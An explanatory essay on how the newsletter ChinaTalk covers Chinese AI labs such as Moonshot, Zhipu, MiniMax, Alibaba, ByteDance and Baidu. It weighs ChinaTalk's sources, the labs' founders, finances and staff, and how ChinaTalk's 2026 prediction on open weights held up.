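# ChinaTalk on Chinese AI labs other than DeepSeek

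## What ChinaTalk publishes about these companies and where its information comes from

ChinaTalk is an American newsletter and podcast about China, technology and US-China relations. Jordan Schneider founded it and was still its editor-in-chief in July 2026, when he appeared on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. He has a master's degree in economics from Peking University and is proficient in Chinese, according to *Jordan Schneider*, a profile by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank where he is an adjunct fellow. Lawfare's *Jordan Schneider* lists the investment firm Bridgewater and the Chinese video company Kwai among his earlier employers.

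Much of what ChinaTalk publishes is about policy, partly because of who reads it. In *What is ChinaTalk?*, an undated and apparently old page, Schneider counted over 35,000 free subscribers and told advertisers that thousands of senior officials and business leaders rely on the newsletter. A typical recent episode, released on 16 November 2026, was about a new American rule on chip exports.

Reporting on the Chinese companies that train AI models became a full-time job at ChinaTalk in July 2025, when Irene Zhang joined the staff after three years of contributing on nights and weekends. ChinaTalk announced her hiring in *Kimi*. By July 2026, Lily Ottinger and Aqib Zakaria were also staff writers. The three discussed their scenarios for Chinese AI governance with Schneider in *Kimi and Xi*, an episode about what would follow if a Chinese company built a "Mythos-class" model, ChinaTalk's term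 for a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anthropic at first withheld Claude Mythos from general release because of its skill at finding software flaws. Zhang was still writing for the newsletter in September 2026.

### Six companies, and two ways to release a model

DeepSeek is the Chinese AI company best known abroad, and its R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. ChinaTalk also follows its rivals. People in the field call each of them a "lab", which can mean a company that trains its own large models or a team that does so inside a bigger firm.

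Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen family, which the South China Morning Post has ranked beside DeepSeek's R1 among China's open models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup founded in 2023, makes Kimi. Fortune (2026) reported that the American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 on a Kimi model. Zhipu, founded in 2019 and called Z.ai abroad, makes the GLM models. MiniMax, founded in 2021, runs a video generator and a companion app. It released its open MiniMax-M2 language model in October 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Firms MiniMax, Zhipu Clear Hong Kong IPO Hearings*. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trains the Doubao-Seed models behind its chatbot Doubao. The search company Baidu makes Ernie. Jane Zhang reported for Bloomberg in *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race* (2024) that Ernie's chatbot had lost its lead in popularity to Doubao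 that year.

A model of this kind is a vast set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. According to Scientific American, American companies generally keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers, so customers can use a model without holding a copy. People use these closed models through the maker's app or through an API, a paid interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model. ChinaTalk and its guests often call such models "open source."

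The labels describe models more than companies. ByteDance offers Doubao-Seed-2.0 through its app and API (TechNode, 2026), but Jiang reports in *ByteDance unleashes open-source model to challenge AI systems from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud* that it has also put a smaller model, Seed-OSS-36B, on a public download site. A model's label can also change. When Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API in November 2026, it promised to release the weights later (Willison, 2026). The distinction matters to reporters because outsiders can examine an open-weight model and check some of its maker's claims about it.

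### Where the facts come from

ChinaTalk's fullest portrait of a founder is *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, a translated interview with Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot. Yang spoke to the Chinese tech outlet Overseas Unicorn about his company and AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work). The interview is valuable because he was talking to Chinese interviewers for Chinese readers, at a length that few foreign reporters get. The translation links to the original, so anyone who reads Chinese can check the wording.

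ChinaTalk published the interview in English in March 2025, more than a year after it appeared in Chinese on 21 February 2024, and DeepSeek had changed the industry in between. Yang's views on publishing weights show how much can become outdated in such a gap. In February 2024 he told another outlet, Tencent News, that it would most likely be unreasonable for a company with a leading model to give it away. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025, and Yang had not publicly explained the change.

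ChinaTalk states the original date of the conversation in its introduction to the translation. Its July 2025 article on K2 gives only the month of the translation, not that of the conversation. The article quotes Yang on how much text a model can take in at once ("Now, we can reach hundreds of thousands"), a remark he had made almost seventeen months earlier.

For fresher evidence, ChinaTalk turned to Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site where Moonshot's engineers post often and sometimes in great detail. Moonshot's K2 model is a mixture of experts, a design in which only a few of many sub-networks work on each piece of text. The engineer Liu Shaowei wrote that Moonshot had largely copied DeepSeek's V3 model and raised the number of experts from 256 to 384. His colleague Su Jianlin added that both models use eight experts at a time, so K2 uses one in 48 of its experts and V3 uses one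 in 32. Su wrote that Moonshot had spent a long time testing a ratio of one in eight and moved on only after fixing an infrastructure problem.

People outside Moonshot can confirm K2's number of experts by downloading the model, but they can't confirm Liu's explanation that the company copied DeepSeek's design because it had tested others and found none that truly beat it. Engineers also write knowing that colleagues, recruits and censors will read them, and few show where they held back. One who did was a DeepSeek researcher whose blog post supplied the material for *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), and who broke off a remark about communism with the words "I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise".

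Interviews with company staff let ChinaTalk ask its own questions. The main example is its interview with Zixuan Li, Zhipu's director of product and generative-AI strategy. Schneider, Zhang and the American researcher Nathan Lambert spoke to him on 29 October 2025 for ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook* (2025), an episode released on 21 November. Li speaks for his employer, and a good part of his job is selling. In Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts*, a transcript from another podcast, he says he runs Zhipu's global partnerships, its API services and its subscription plan for programmers. He is a good source on how those products work and who buys them, but he can offer only an outsider's opinions on competitors. For example, when asked about reports that DeepSeek was biased against people who had studied abroad, he replied that there was no bias, because such companies want the best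 people.

Even on Zhipu itself, Li mostly sees the part he manages. He told ChinaTalk that the United States brings in half of overseas revenue, which sounds like a fact about the whole company. Zhipu's stock-market prospectus gives a different picture for another line of business, the models it installs on customers' own machines. In the first nine months of 2025 that work earned almost 18 million yuan in Malaysia and Singapore and 860,000 yuan in the United States. The two statements can both be true if Li meant the overseas platform he runs, and he probably did. A listener with only the interview would not know to ask. (The transcript needs care too: it was evidently made by software, and Zhipu comes out as "Drupu AI".)

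That prospectus is one of two that ChinaTalk has used. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026, according to China Innovation Watch (2026), and securities law required both to publish long accounts of their customers, suppliers and risks. These are the most reliable facts in ChinaTalk's coverage, because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors. However, the prospectuses leave some customers and suppliers unnamed. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* matched Zhipu's description of an unnamed telecom customer, including its registered capital, to the Ningxia branch of China Telecom. MiniMax identified the cloud companies that supply its compute (the chips and computing time that models need) only by letters.

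A prospectus is also a sales document, and the writer pointed out that each company defined AGI in a way that suited its own products. Zhipu's prospectus ranked Chinese model companies by their 2024 market share, with iFlytek first, Zhipu second, Alibaba third and Baidu fifth. ChinaTalk gave the year and took the table as a reminder not to write off older, state-linked companies. A reader commented that the shares had almost certainly changed a great deal after DeepSeek's success, which is surely right. Relying on prospectuses also leaves out companies that have not gone public, such as Moonshot, which still had not done so in July 2026, when Zhang said she looked forward to reading its filings.

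Ottinger visited Moonshot and MiniMax, apparently on a group tour in late April and early May 2026, and compared their working cultures in a way that no filing would. Visits can also show differences between leaders and staff. Afra Wang recalls in *Mandate of AI* that the founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all said publicly that they are building toward AGI, while researchers who met the visitors in person gave far more modest answers.

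In Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, another traveler frankly discussed how far to trust such impressions. The hosts were doing their best to look good, and the group generally met only a few people at each company, who may not have been typical. Some meetings took place in formal conference rooms where sensitive questions about the authorities were out of place. A Chinese newspaper, *The Beijing News*, later quoted an anonymous source who called the exchange a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas.

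Several of the outsiders ChinaTalk draws on were on the same tour. Wang, who has written guest columns for ChinaTalk under the name Afra, was there with Lambert and Kevin Xu, an analyst whose arguments the staff debate on the podcast. Xu wrote in Interconnected (2026) that he met with eleven labs and institutes on the trip. When these people agree about the mood in Chinese AI, they are partly reporting the same conversations, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among observers who traveled separately.

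Lambert is the outside analyst most important to this coverage. He writes the newsletter Interconnects, and ChinaTalk has quoted him on the quality of Chinese models and had him as a guest and as a co-host for the Li interview. When those pieces appeared, he worked at the Allen Institute for AI, where he led the later stages of training for the open Olmo models. He announced his departure in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* in June 2026. He now directs Trillium Labs, a non-profit for open AI research, according to the newsletter's *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*.

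He told Li that he uses several Chinese models for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, stronger one. His technical judgments deserve weight because he knows the models from using them as well as from their test scores. His alarm about America losing ground deserves some discount, because he works on open research and wants more funding for it. In the passage that ChinaTalk quoted when K2 came out, he went from praising the model to calling for money for such research in the United States and Europe. The same article carried a sponsor's notice from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that steers people toward careers in reducing AI risk, though the sponsorship doesn't seem to have affected the article's account of Moonshot.

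### Who gets the attention

ChinaTalk covers the six companies unevenly. Moonshot has had a translated interview, a long article on K2 and much of an episode on its successor, K3. Zhipu has had the Li interview and half of the article on the prospectuses. The other half covers MiniMax. Alibaba's Qwen team comes up often, usually in discussions of broader topics.

ByteDance and Baidu are mostly absent from these pieces. ByteDance is mentioned as a comparison, such as when Li says that it dominates the Chinese market for API services. Baidu appears in the market-share table and in a remark that it had added DeepSeek's models to its products. ChinaTalk may have covered either company at length elsewhere, but Zhang said in its July 2026 episode that "we don't hear enough about ByteDance."

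ChinaTalk covers ByteDance less than the company's size would suggest. ByteDance budgeted 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) for AI in 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026), and its chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users, the most of any chatbot in China, according to Lingua Sinica. The gap is probably partly because the startups need and seek foreign attention, and their open models give foreigners something to test, while ByteDance has a huge audience at home and sells its best language models as closed services. As a result, statements about "Chinese labs" in ChinaTalk often rest on what two or three startups say and do.

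Some information about ByteDance is available. Xu met people from Seed, its research division, on the spring tour. Zhang Chi, a former Seed researcher, described working there in Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*. He had already left for a university post, so he had no employer's product to promote. Epoch AI, a research group, read more than 1,600 job advertisements from six Chinese companies to learn what skills they lack and which chips they use, which required no access to the companies. The sample included ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the three startups, but not Baidu.

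## Founders, staff, money and products: how the companies differ

When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, ChinaTalk concluded that "there is no single path to success for Chinese frontier labs." It was comparing Moonshot with DeepSeek, whose head, Liang Wenfeng, paid for research out of his hedge fund, turned away outside investors and hired graduates of Chinese universities. Moonshot had ordinary venture investors, a founder with an American doctorate and staff from a wider range of schools, and it still produced a leading open model.

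The thesis is easier to accept if success means a strong model than if it means a company that can cover its costs, since both startups that publish accounts lost far more in 2025 than they took in. DeepSeek has also become less of an exception. On ChinaTalk's July 2026 podcast, Irene Zhang said it had raised about 50 billion yuan (around $7.5 billion by her figure) from investors including Tencent, the battery maker CATL and state funds. Liang put 20 billion yuan of his own money into the round to keep control.

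### Moonshot

Yang Zhilin, born in Guangdong in 1992, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and worked at Google Brain and Meta AI. He is first author of Transformer-XL, a well-known paper on extending a model's context, the amount of text it can process at once. His idea of AGI builds on that research. In the interview ChinaTalk translated, he said every problem is essentially a long-context problem.

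He based his argument on how context lengths had grown. By his count, a standard method of the early 2010s used about five words of context. Later networks handled about 20 and then several dozen, and the first transformers, the design behind today's language models, handled several thousand. He said that today's problems would disappear if a model could handle a billion.

Developers often adapt a model to a customer by fine-tuning it, or training it further on suitable examples. Yang expected the extra context to eliminate this step. A model that could keep a person's whole history of files and conversations in its context, and follow it accurately, would fit that person's preferences without new training. The early Kimi chatbot was a first step, as users could give it 50 résumés to screen.

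The history is weaker evidence than Yang suggested, because each generation of models also had more data and computing power than the last. In the same interview, he said that scaling up such inputs was the only thing that had worked in 70 or 80 years of AI research. He also conceded that length is of little use unless the model stays accurate across it.

Yang wanted to combine OpenAI's idealism about technology with ByteDance's approach to business. He planned an app so common that "all your relatives are using it", and expected to fund it with advertising and fees for completed tasks. He estimated that reaching AGI would cost tens of billions of dollars.

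By mid-2025 Moonshot had raised about $1 billion, according to ChinaTalk, and Alibaba had become its largest backer in 2024. Seven venture firms had funded Yang's previous company, Recurrent AI, but only two of them invested in Moonshot. The other five filed an arbitration case against him, alleging that he had started Moonshot without getting the required waivers from them.

Moonshot first tried to attract users through advertising. In 2024 it spent more on ads than any other AI company in China, according to the analytics firm AppGrowing, and users of two big video sites complained about the constant Kimi ads. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's R1 became famous without such a campaign, Moonshot dropped most of its advertising on other companies' platforms and put the resources into its models. The engineer Justin Wong wrote that DeepSeek had shown that capability is the best advertisement.

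A year later, ChinaTalk's staff still saw no obvious way for Moonshot to make a lot of money. In the July 2026 episode, Zhang called it "kind of a purist" that had not been aggressive about anything commercial. Ottinger, back from visiting its office, described relaxed people in their thirties, many of them from Carnegie Mellon, in conference rooms named after American rock bands. To Ottinger, the culture seemed healthier and more sustainable than MiniMax's, and nobody seemed very worried about revenue. Ottinger didn't say what was wrong at MiniMax, so the comparison is hard to treat as more than a first impression.

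Schneider was skeptical. He compared Moonshot to OpenAI in 2021, before it needed to be a business, and asked how a company gets from a valuation of $30 billion to $500 billion without selling something. He had put Moonshot's value at $75 billion earlier in the conversation, so neither figure for the company is reliable. Investors were willing to wait. According to the news digest Observatory Agent Phenomenology, Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Moonshot was seeking up to $1 billion at a valuation of about $18 billion, more than four times its December valuation.

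Schneider also said that Moonshot gets all of its computing power from Alibaba. If he is right, the startup with the most independent spirit depends on a direct competitor for computing power as well as funding.

### Zhipu and MiniMax

In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Zhipu's chief scientist, who has been at Tsinghua University for about 20 years, recalls that the company spun off from Tsinghua research in 2019 with the university's strong support. Zixuan Li told ChinaTalk, in the interview that Cognitive Revolution transcribed, that Zhipu's early work included AMiner, a search engine for academic papers. The company turned to language models in 2020.

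Li said that in 2024 Zhipu trained its models to do well on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two answers and vote for the better one. In 2025, after products such as Anthropic's Claude Code became popular, the company shifted to programming and to agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. He said people pay for help with code, but nobody pays to chat on Zhipu's site.

Zhipu's work on customers' own machines suits public bodies worried about privacy. ChinaTalk found that telecom companies, most of them state-owned, provided 13.6% of the revenue from this work in the first nine months of 2025, and other public-sector clients provided 29.4%. Together they provided 43%. Zhipu did not disclose the public sector's share of its total revenue.

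Zhipu named five private customers, including the dairy company Mengniu, which used its model for an "AI nutritionist", and a recruitment site that built a chatbot for jobseekers. The list also included AMiner, a search engine that Li described as Zhipu's own early project, which leaves four customers as evidence of outside demand.

MiniMax sells mainly to consumers. Its biggest earner is a companion app, called Talkie abroad and Xingye in China, in which people talk to invented characters. The app had about 20 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 5.6 million for its video generator. MiniMax cut its marketing budget by 90% in the same period. Moonshot also cut back on advertising, but less drastically.

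The average Talkie customer spent only $5 in those nine months, less than in 2024. That average must cover paying customers alone, and most people who talk to Talkie's characters evidently pay nothing. If all twenty million had spent $5 each, the total would have been $100 million, but MiniMax's revenue from all its products for the whole year was $79 million.

The companies' definitions of AGI differ just as much, and each suits its company's products. Zhipu expects language models to pass through five stages, from basic training through "self-learning" and "self-perception" to consciousness, and warned that it could not guarantee the last two. MiniMax defined its goal as AI that performs the full range of human intellectual tasks. It argued that progress depends on models that handle sight and sound as well as text, because people use all three to deal with the world. MiniMax sells models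 of this kind. Yang's emphasis on long documents also matches his company's product, although the research came first.

The two companies are more alike in how they get computing power. MiniMax owns no training clusters and rents its computing power from cloud companies in China and Singapore. Zhipu bought hardware in 2022 and 2023, but by 2025 its five largest suppliers were all cloud providers. Tencent invested in both companies, through a subsidiary in MiniMax's case. An Alibaba subsidiary was also a major investor in MiniMax, and the delivery company Meituan invested in Zhipu. Zhipu has attracted much more state money than MiniMax, whose shareholders include the game studio miHoYo. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority put $65 million into MiniMax's listing.

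The "no single path" thesis needs qualifying. The three startups have different founders, customers and theories of AGI, but all depend on rented or borrowed machines and on money from large technology companies that train competing models.

For 2025 as a whole, Fortune gives these results:

| | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $79 million | 724 million yuan ($104.8 million) |
| Growth on 2024 | 159% | 132% |
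| Reported loss | $250 million (adjusted) | 4.7 billion yuan ($680 million) |

MiniMax earned 70% of its revenue abroad. The companies' losses are not strictly comparable, because adjusted losses leave out some items that total losses include, but each company lost at least three times its revenue.

When MiniMax and Zhipu listed in January 2026, the stock market valued MiniMax at nearly twice as much as Zhipu. By July Zhipu was worth about six times as much as MiniMax, according to an article summarized in *Around the Horn (26th episode)* from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. A Zhipu salesperson told KrASIA, a business news site, that demand had risen sharply after the company released GLM 5 around February. But Schneider noted, also in July, that Zhipu's shares had fallen 45% in a month, which he blamed on Moonshot's new model. Because one competitor's release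 can move share prices this much, they are weak evidence of whose strategy will last.

### Alibaba

Alibaba has a profitable business to draw on, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has made the most ambitious claims about AI. On 24 September 2025 he told the company's annual technology conference that AGI now appeared inevitable but would be only a beginning, and that artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses people and improves itself, would follow.

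*Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, a guest column by Afra Wang for ChinaTalk, includes the full text of Wu's speech. Wu described three stages of AI. It first learned from human writing, and it is now learning to act by using software tools and writing code. In the last stage, it would take in raw data from the physical world and retrain itself using the results of its own actions. Wu gave the example of a carmaker, which today designs next year's model from surveys and meetings that provide only second-hand information. He said a superintelligence with access to all the data about the cars could design a better one directly.

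Wang saw the speech as a sign of a real change in outlook. Chinese technology executives usually talk about AI as a practical tool. Alibaba had avoided grand visions since 2020, when the authorities halted its affiliate Ant's stock-market listing after a speech by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Wu also rarely speaks in public. In Wang's view, this was the first speech from a major Chinese technology firm devoted entirely to superintelligence.

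Schneider, introducing the column, agreed that Wu seemed sincere, but thought the stock market probably explained more. Alibaba's shares had jumped because its cloud business was growing and it had renewed its promise to spend about $50 billion on AI over three years. Investors everywhere were rewarding companies for such spending.

The text of the speech better supports Schneider's view. Wu ended by describing AI models as the next operating system and the text they generate as the new electricity, with Alibaba Cloud supplying both. Wang's evidence shows that the speech was unusual and perhaps brave, but not that Alibaba's outlook had changed. During five weeks in China that August and September, Wang also found that AI founders were still watching Silicon Valley for the next breakthrough to chase.

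Less than six months later, Alibaba lost Lin Junyang, who had led the Qwen team since 2022 and was the person most closely associated with the company's models. He submitted his resignation on 3 March 2026, TechNode reported, while Alibaba was reorganizing the lab. Early the next morning he wrote on X, "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen," as quoted in Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026). He had released a set of well-received small models two days earlier. Yu Bowen, who ran post-training (the later phase, in which a model learns to follow instructions), left at about the same time.

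Lin's post gave no reason for leaving, and the explanations come mostly from unnamed insiders. In Yicai's *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, Lu (2026) reports one insider's claim that Alibaba sets rival teams to work on the same project and that Lin had been competing with Steven Hoi, a prominent AI scholar. In *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he had heard, but not confirmed, that Alibaba had put a recruit from Google in charge of Qwen. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* also cites fights over resources and pressure to make money.

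The most specific account appears in the AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's profile, which calls for some caution because it gets the year of Lin's exit wrong. According to the digest, Lin wanted to keep post-training together with pretraining, the long first phase on huge amounts of text, while the market was moving toward separating them. ByteDance's Doubao team reportedly separates them. Li told ChinaTalk that Zhipu's two teams sit next to each other and work toward a single goal. If these descriptions are right, Chinese companies disagree even about how to organize the people who train a model, which supports ChinaTalk's thesis better than the differences in funding do.

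ChinaTalk discussed the shake-up in a live show with Kevin Xu on 12 March. They treated it as part of a wider problem in Chinese AI, where people have less computing power, smaller financial rewards and more political constraints than their counterparts in the West. That may be why some researchers leave. But the reports from inside Alibaba are mainly about a reorganization and who would run what, and American companies lose senior researchers over such things too.

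KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* reported that one investor thought rebuilding the team could delay Qwen by six months to a year if the whole group left. CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) reported that Wu promised more research spending and more hiring. The team had still launched Qwen3.6-Plus by April, although work on it probably began under Lin.

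### ByteDance and Baidu

ChinaTalk's coverage of ByteDance mostly concerns its size. Li said that a company that large can compete for the top position in text, video and speech at once, with a separate team for each. He guessed that each team has a core of 10 or 20 people and another 80 to 100 who prepare data and run the training. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, from April 2026, names ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 among the Chinese video models that can compete globally. According to China AI Map's *ByteDance Doubao + Seed*, ByteDance recruited Wu Yonghui from Google DeepMind, where he was a vice president, and he has led its research division since February 2025.

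Baidu gained little from starting early. ChinaTalk covered the launch of its chatbot in March 2023 with *Countdown to ERNIE*, in which Irene Zhang (2023) translated a range of Chinese commentary. Baidu had set up a language-processing department in 2010 and released its first Ernie model in 2019. It also had its own AI chips, large data centers and years of search data. One analyst concluded that it led in computing power, algorithms and data.

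A technology blogger known as Boss Fei predicted that Baidu's chatbot would be stupid. He pointed to the company's image generator, which had drawn a cat in front of an American flag when asked for "a patriotic cat". Baidu responded by banning "patriotic" and related words from requests. Boss Fei took this to mean that the company could not fix the underlying model, and he doubted that a few weeks of overtime would produce a good chatbot.

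Boss Fei's doubts have held up better than the analyst's confidence. According to Zhipu's prospectus, Baidu had 4.7% of the Chinese language model market in 2024, behind Alibaba with 6.4% and Zhipu with 6.6%. iFlytek led with 9.4%, and the top five companies together had only a third of the market. These figures predate DeepSeek's rise.

Baidu's founder, Robin Li, now argues that applications matter more than chips or models alone. Campbell (2026), in *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*, describes Baidu as tailoring its AI to particular uses such as robotaxis and digital humans. This strategy is reasonable because Baidu has a large existing business, and also convenient because its models have lost their lead.

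### Where the staff come from

Tsinghua supplies people to much of the industry, including Zhipu's founders and many of Moonshot's founding team. *Eight Days in China*, White's account of a visit to the labs, describes one of the university's AI institutes as the center of "a remarkable talent pipeline". Lin, who studied English and then linguistics, came to Alibaba from Peking University. MiniMax's founder came from SenseTime, an older Chinese AI company.

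Many of the researchers are young. The average age in MiniMax's research and development team is under 30, and Lin was 32 when Alibaba promoted him to one of its highest technical ranks. Li said that many people at Zhipu are working on doctorates while they train its models, and that they consider the GLM models their greatest achievement, so they have little reason to set that work aside for a thesis. Li's core team has 100 to 200 people, about the size Lambert gave for the core team at a company like OpenAI.

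Lambert noticed the same thing on his tour in spring 2026. A summary of his notes, bayesiansapien's *Lambert* (2026), lists treating students as peers among the main differences from Western labs, along with less ego over rank. He visited six institutions in 36 hours, so he could see who worked there but hardly had time to judge their egos. Li's account is the better evidence on students, because he works with them.

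Foreign experience seems to matter less to colleagues than outsiders assume. Li has a master's degree from MIT and guessed that about ten people at Zhipu know it. When he returned to China, Moonshot and MiniMax rejected or ignored his applications. Yet Yang at Moonshot and Wu Yonghui at ByteDance both previously worked at American companies. The number of researchers returning to China has been limited. In December 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment concluded from new data in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that America's strength in AI endures and depends on Chinese talent.

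Within China, the richest companies get first pick of staff. Li named ByteDance and Alibaba as able to pay the most, while startups look for people who will accept less for the chance to build something. Ottinger said that the companies "all poach employees from each other", and recent departures from Alibaba support this. Zhou Chang, a former technical head of its large models, left in 2024 to work on Doubao at ByteDance, and Alibaba began arbitration against him under a non-compete agreement, according to Caixin Global. Hui Binyuan, who led Qwen's programming model, reportedly went to Meta in January 2026. After Lin resigned, an AI executive at ByteDance told reporters that Lin was "at least a USD 100 million talent".

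## Why the companies publish their models, and whether they will continue

In February 2024, Yang Zhilin argued against publishing a leading model. He expected open models to stay behind because, he said, contributors to open projects often lack the computing power to test their ideas, while closed projects attract concentrated talent and capital. He thought the companies that published were usually laggards, or were releasing a small model to cause a stir.

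Moonshot published Kimi K2 seventeen months later, and its engineer Justin Wong gave three reasons in a Zhihu post that ChinaTalk translated. The company wanted recognition, and a closed K2 would have received much less. It also wanted help from outside developers, who within 24 hours had compressed K2 and adapted it to run on Apple computers, which Moonshot had nobody to spare for. Wong cared most about the third reason, quality. Outsiders can test a published model, so its maker can't rely on tricks in its app to impress people.

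K2 is more consistent with Yang's rule than it might seem, because Moonshot was still behind the American leaders in 2025, and a company in that position gains the most from attention and free labor. Wong's reasons explain why a challenger publishes its models, but only the third would clearly still apply to a company in the lead.

Zixuan Li's account of Zhipu's motives is more commercial. In the interview that Cognitive Revolution transcribed, he put contributing to research first, but he spent longer on how to get into the American market. He said American companies want their data to stay in the United States, so they won't use a Chinese company's API, but they may still run the weights on their own chips or through an American host. Fame in America also helps Zhipu at home, because Chinese technology media follow what well-known Americans post about models, and Chinese corporate customers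 pay attention to a model's reputation abroad.

Zhipu's flagship model was closed in 2024. Li said the company learned from DeepSeek's R1 that it could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API. He called this expanding the cake before taking a bite. Earning the money is harder, because customers often ask him what Zhipu's service offers that the free weights don't. His answers were faster responses, extras such as search, and a subscription that lets programmers stop tracking the cost of each request. He would be happy to attract 5% of Claude Code's users.

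Many researchers also believe in openness for its own sake. Lily Ottinger told ChinaTalk listeners that researchers she met in China had learned from open-source software and wanted to give something back. Some told her "this is in our blood." But *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, reports that Moonshot staff told a visitor in May 2026 that the research team favored publishing while the marketing team wanted closed models for their stronger revenue. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, cite Chinese press reports of a similar split at Alibaba, where the technical team wanted to release weights in full and management cared more about API revenue.

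### ChinaTalk's prediction, and what happened next

In April 2026 ChinaTalk concluded that the people who wanted revenue were winning. Alibaba had just launched Qwen3.6-Plus as a service on its own cloud without publishing the weights, and Zhipu had announced that GLM-5-Turbo would be closed. ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0 was also closed.

ChinaTalk argued that Chinese AI companies were too short of capital to keep giving away their models, which were their most expensive product. Masayoshi Son, whose $20 million had helped Alibaba get started, had put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese AI. Investors from the Gulf had put about $15 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic, but only about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu. The Chinese government praised open source in its policy documents but spent its money on chips.

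ChinaTalk still expected companies to go on publishing small models and others somewhat behind the best in China, partly because distillation makes such models cheap. It also said that even a spectacular open release from DeepSeek would not change the economics for other companies. One reader agreed about the direction but saw only the first sign of a slow move toward a mixture of open and closed models, in which China might still publish far more than the United States.

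The evidence was thin for such a firm headline. Seedance hardly shows a change of policy, because ByteDance's best models were already closed. The rest of the evidence was a few weeks of announcements from two companies.

Zhipu and Moonshot then published the weights of one flagship after another. These are the dates for 2026:

| Model | Launched | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | 13 June | 16 June |
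| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July | 27 July |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 14 August | after about two weeks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 23 October | by 5 November |
| GLM-5.4 (Zhipu) | 23 November | promised, no date given |

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the K3.1 Pro weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face, the main public site for downloading models. Tencent also did the opposite of what ChinaTalk predicted. The April article had listed Tencent's main language models as closed, but according to Willison, the company published the weights of Hy3 in July and of the larger Hy4 Preview in August.

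Alibaba fits the prediction best. It kept Qwen 3.7 Max closed in May, then announced on 19 July that Qwen 3.8 would be open. Willison's log of Chinese releases lists two smaller open Qwen 3.8 models in August, but by late November it had no entry for the weights of the largest, Qwen 3.8 Max. The log is incomplete (it omits the launch of GLM-5.3), so the missing entry is only weak evidence that Alibaba hadn't kept its promise.

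ChinaTalk was therefore wrong about the two startups it covers most closely, at least through November. Its argument about revenue still explains a good deal about how they publish. In every case in the table, the company sold access to the model before it released the weights. On the July podcast, Aqib Zakaria said that companies want to make as much money as they can from a model before they have to ship the next one. Delaying the weights by even two weeks gives the company that long as the only seller.

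Moonshot has also tightened its license terms. K2's license required only that very large commercial users display the model's name. K3's license requires any company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Zhipu uses the permissive MIT license, which lets others host its models without paying. Even so, an October headline in Yicai reported that Amazon's Bedrock cloud service had added GLM-5.3 and would share revenue with Zhipu based on usage.

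It is unclear whether such arrangements can pay for training. Zhipu's shares fell nearly 4% on the day it announced GLM-5.3, and an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence called the company's commercial position "completely unsustainable," according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

Jordan Schneider has offered a more careful version of the economic argument. A company can profit from giving one product away if it sells another that people need alongside it. Nvidia gains from free models because people need chips to run them. Schneider pointed out that Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek have no such product. This is a good reason to doubt that they will publish forever, but it doesn't explain why Alibaba was the company that stepped back from publishing in 2026, since Alibaba has a cloud business that free models could bring customers to.

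### What a free model costs to run

Irene Zhang raised a related problem on the podcast. Xi Jinping was offering AI to poorer countries, but K3 cost more than earlier Chinese open models. Moonshot charges customers $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) they send to K3 and $15 per million it produces. Schneider replied that the price wouldn't matter once Moonshot published the weights.

K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Nvidia's H200, a chip widely used to run such models, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 12 chips. Twelve chips would leave about 130 gigabytes for all the conversations in progress. H200s usually come in servers of eight, so a buyer would probably end up with 16.

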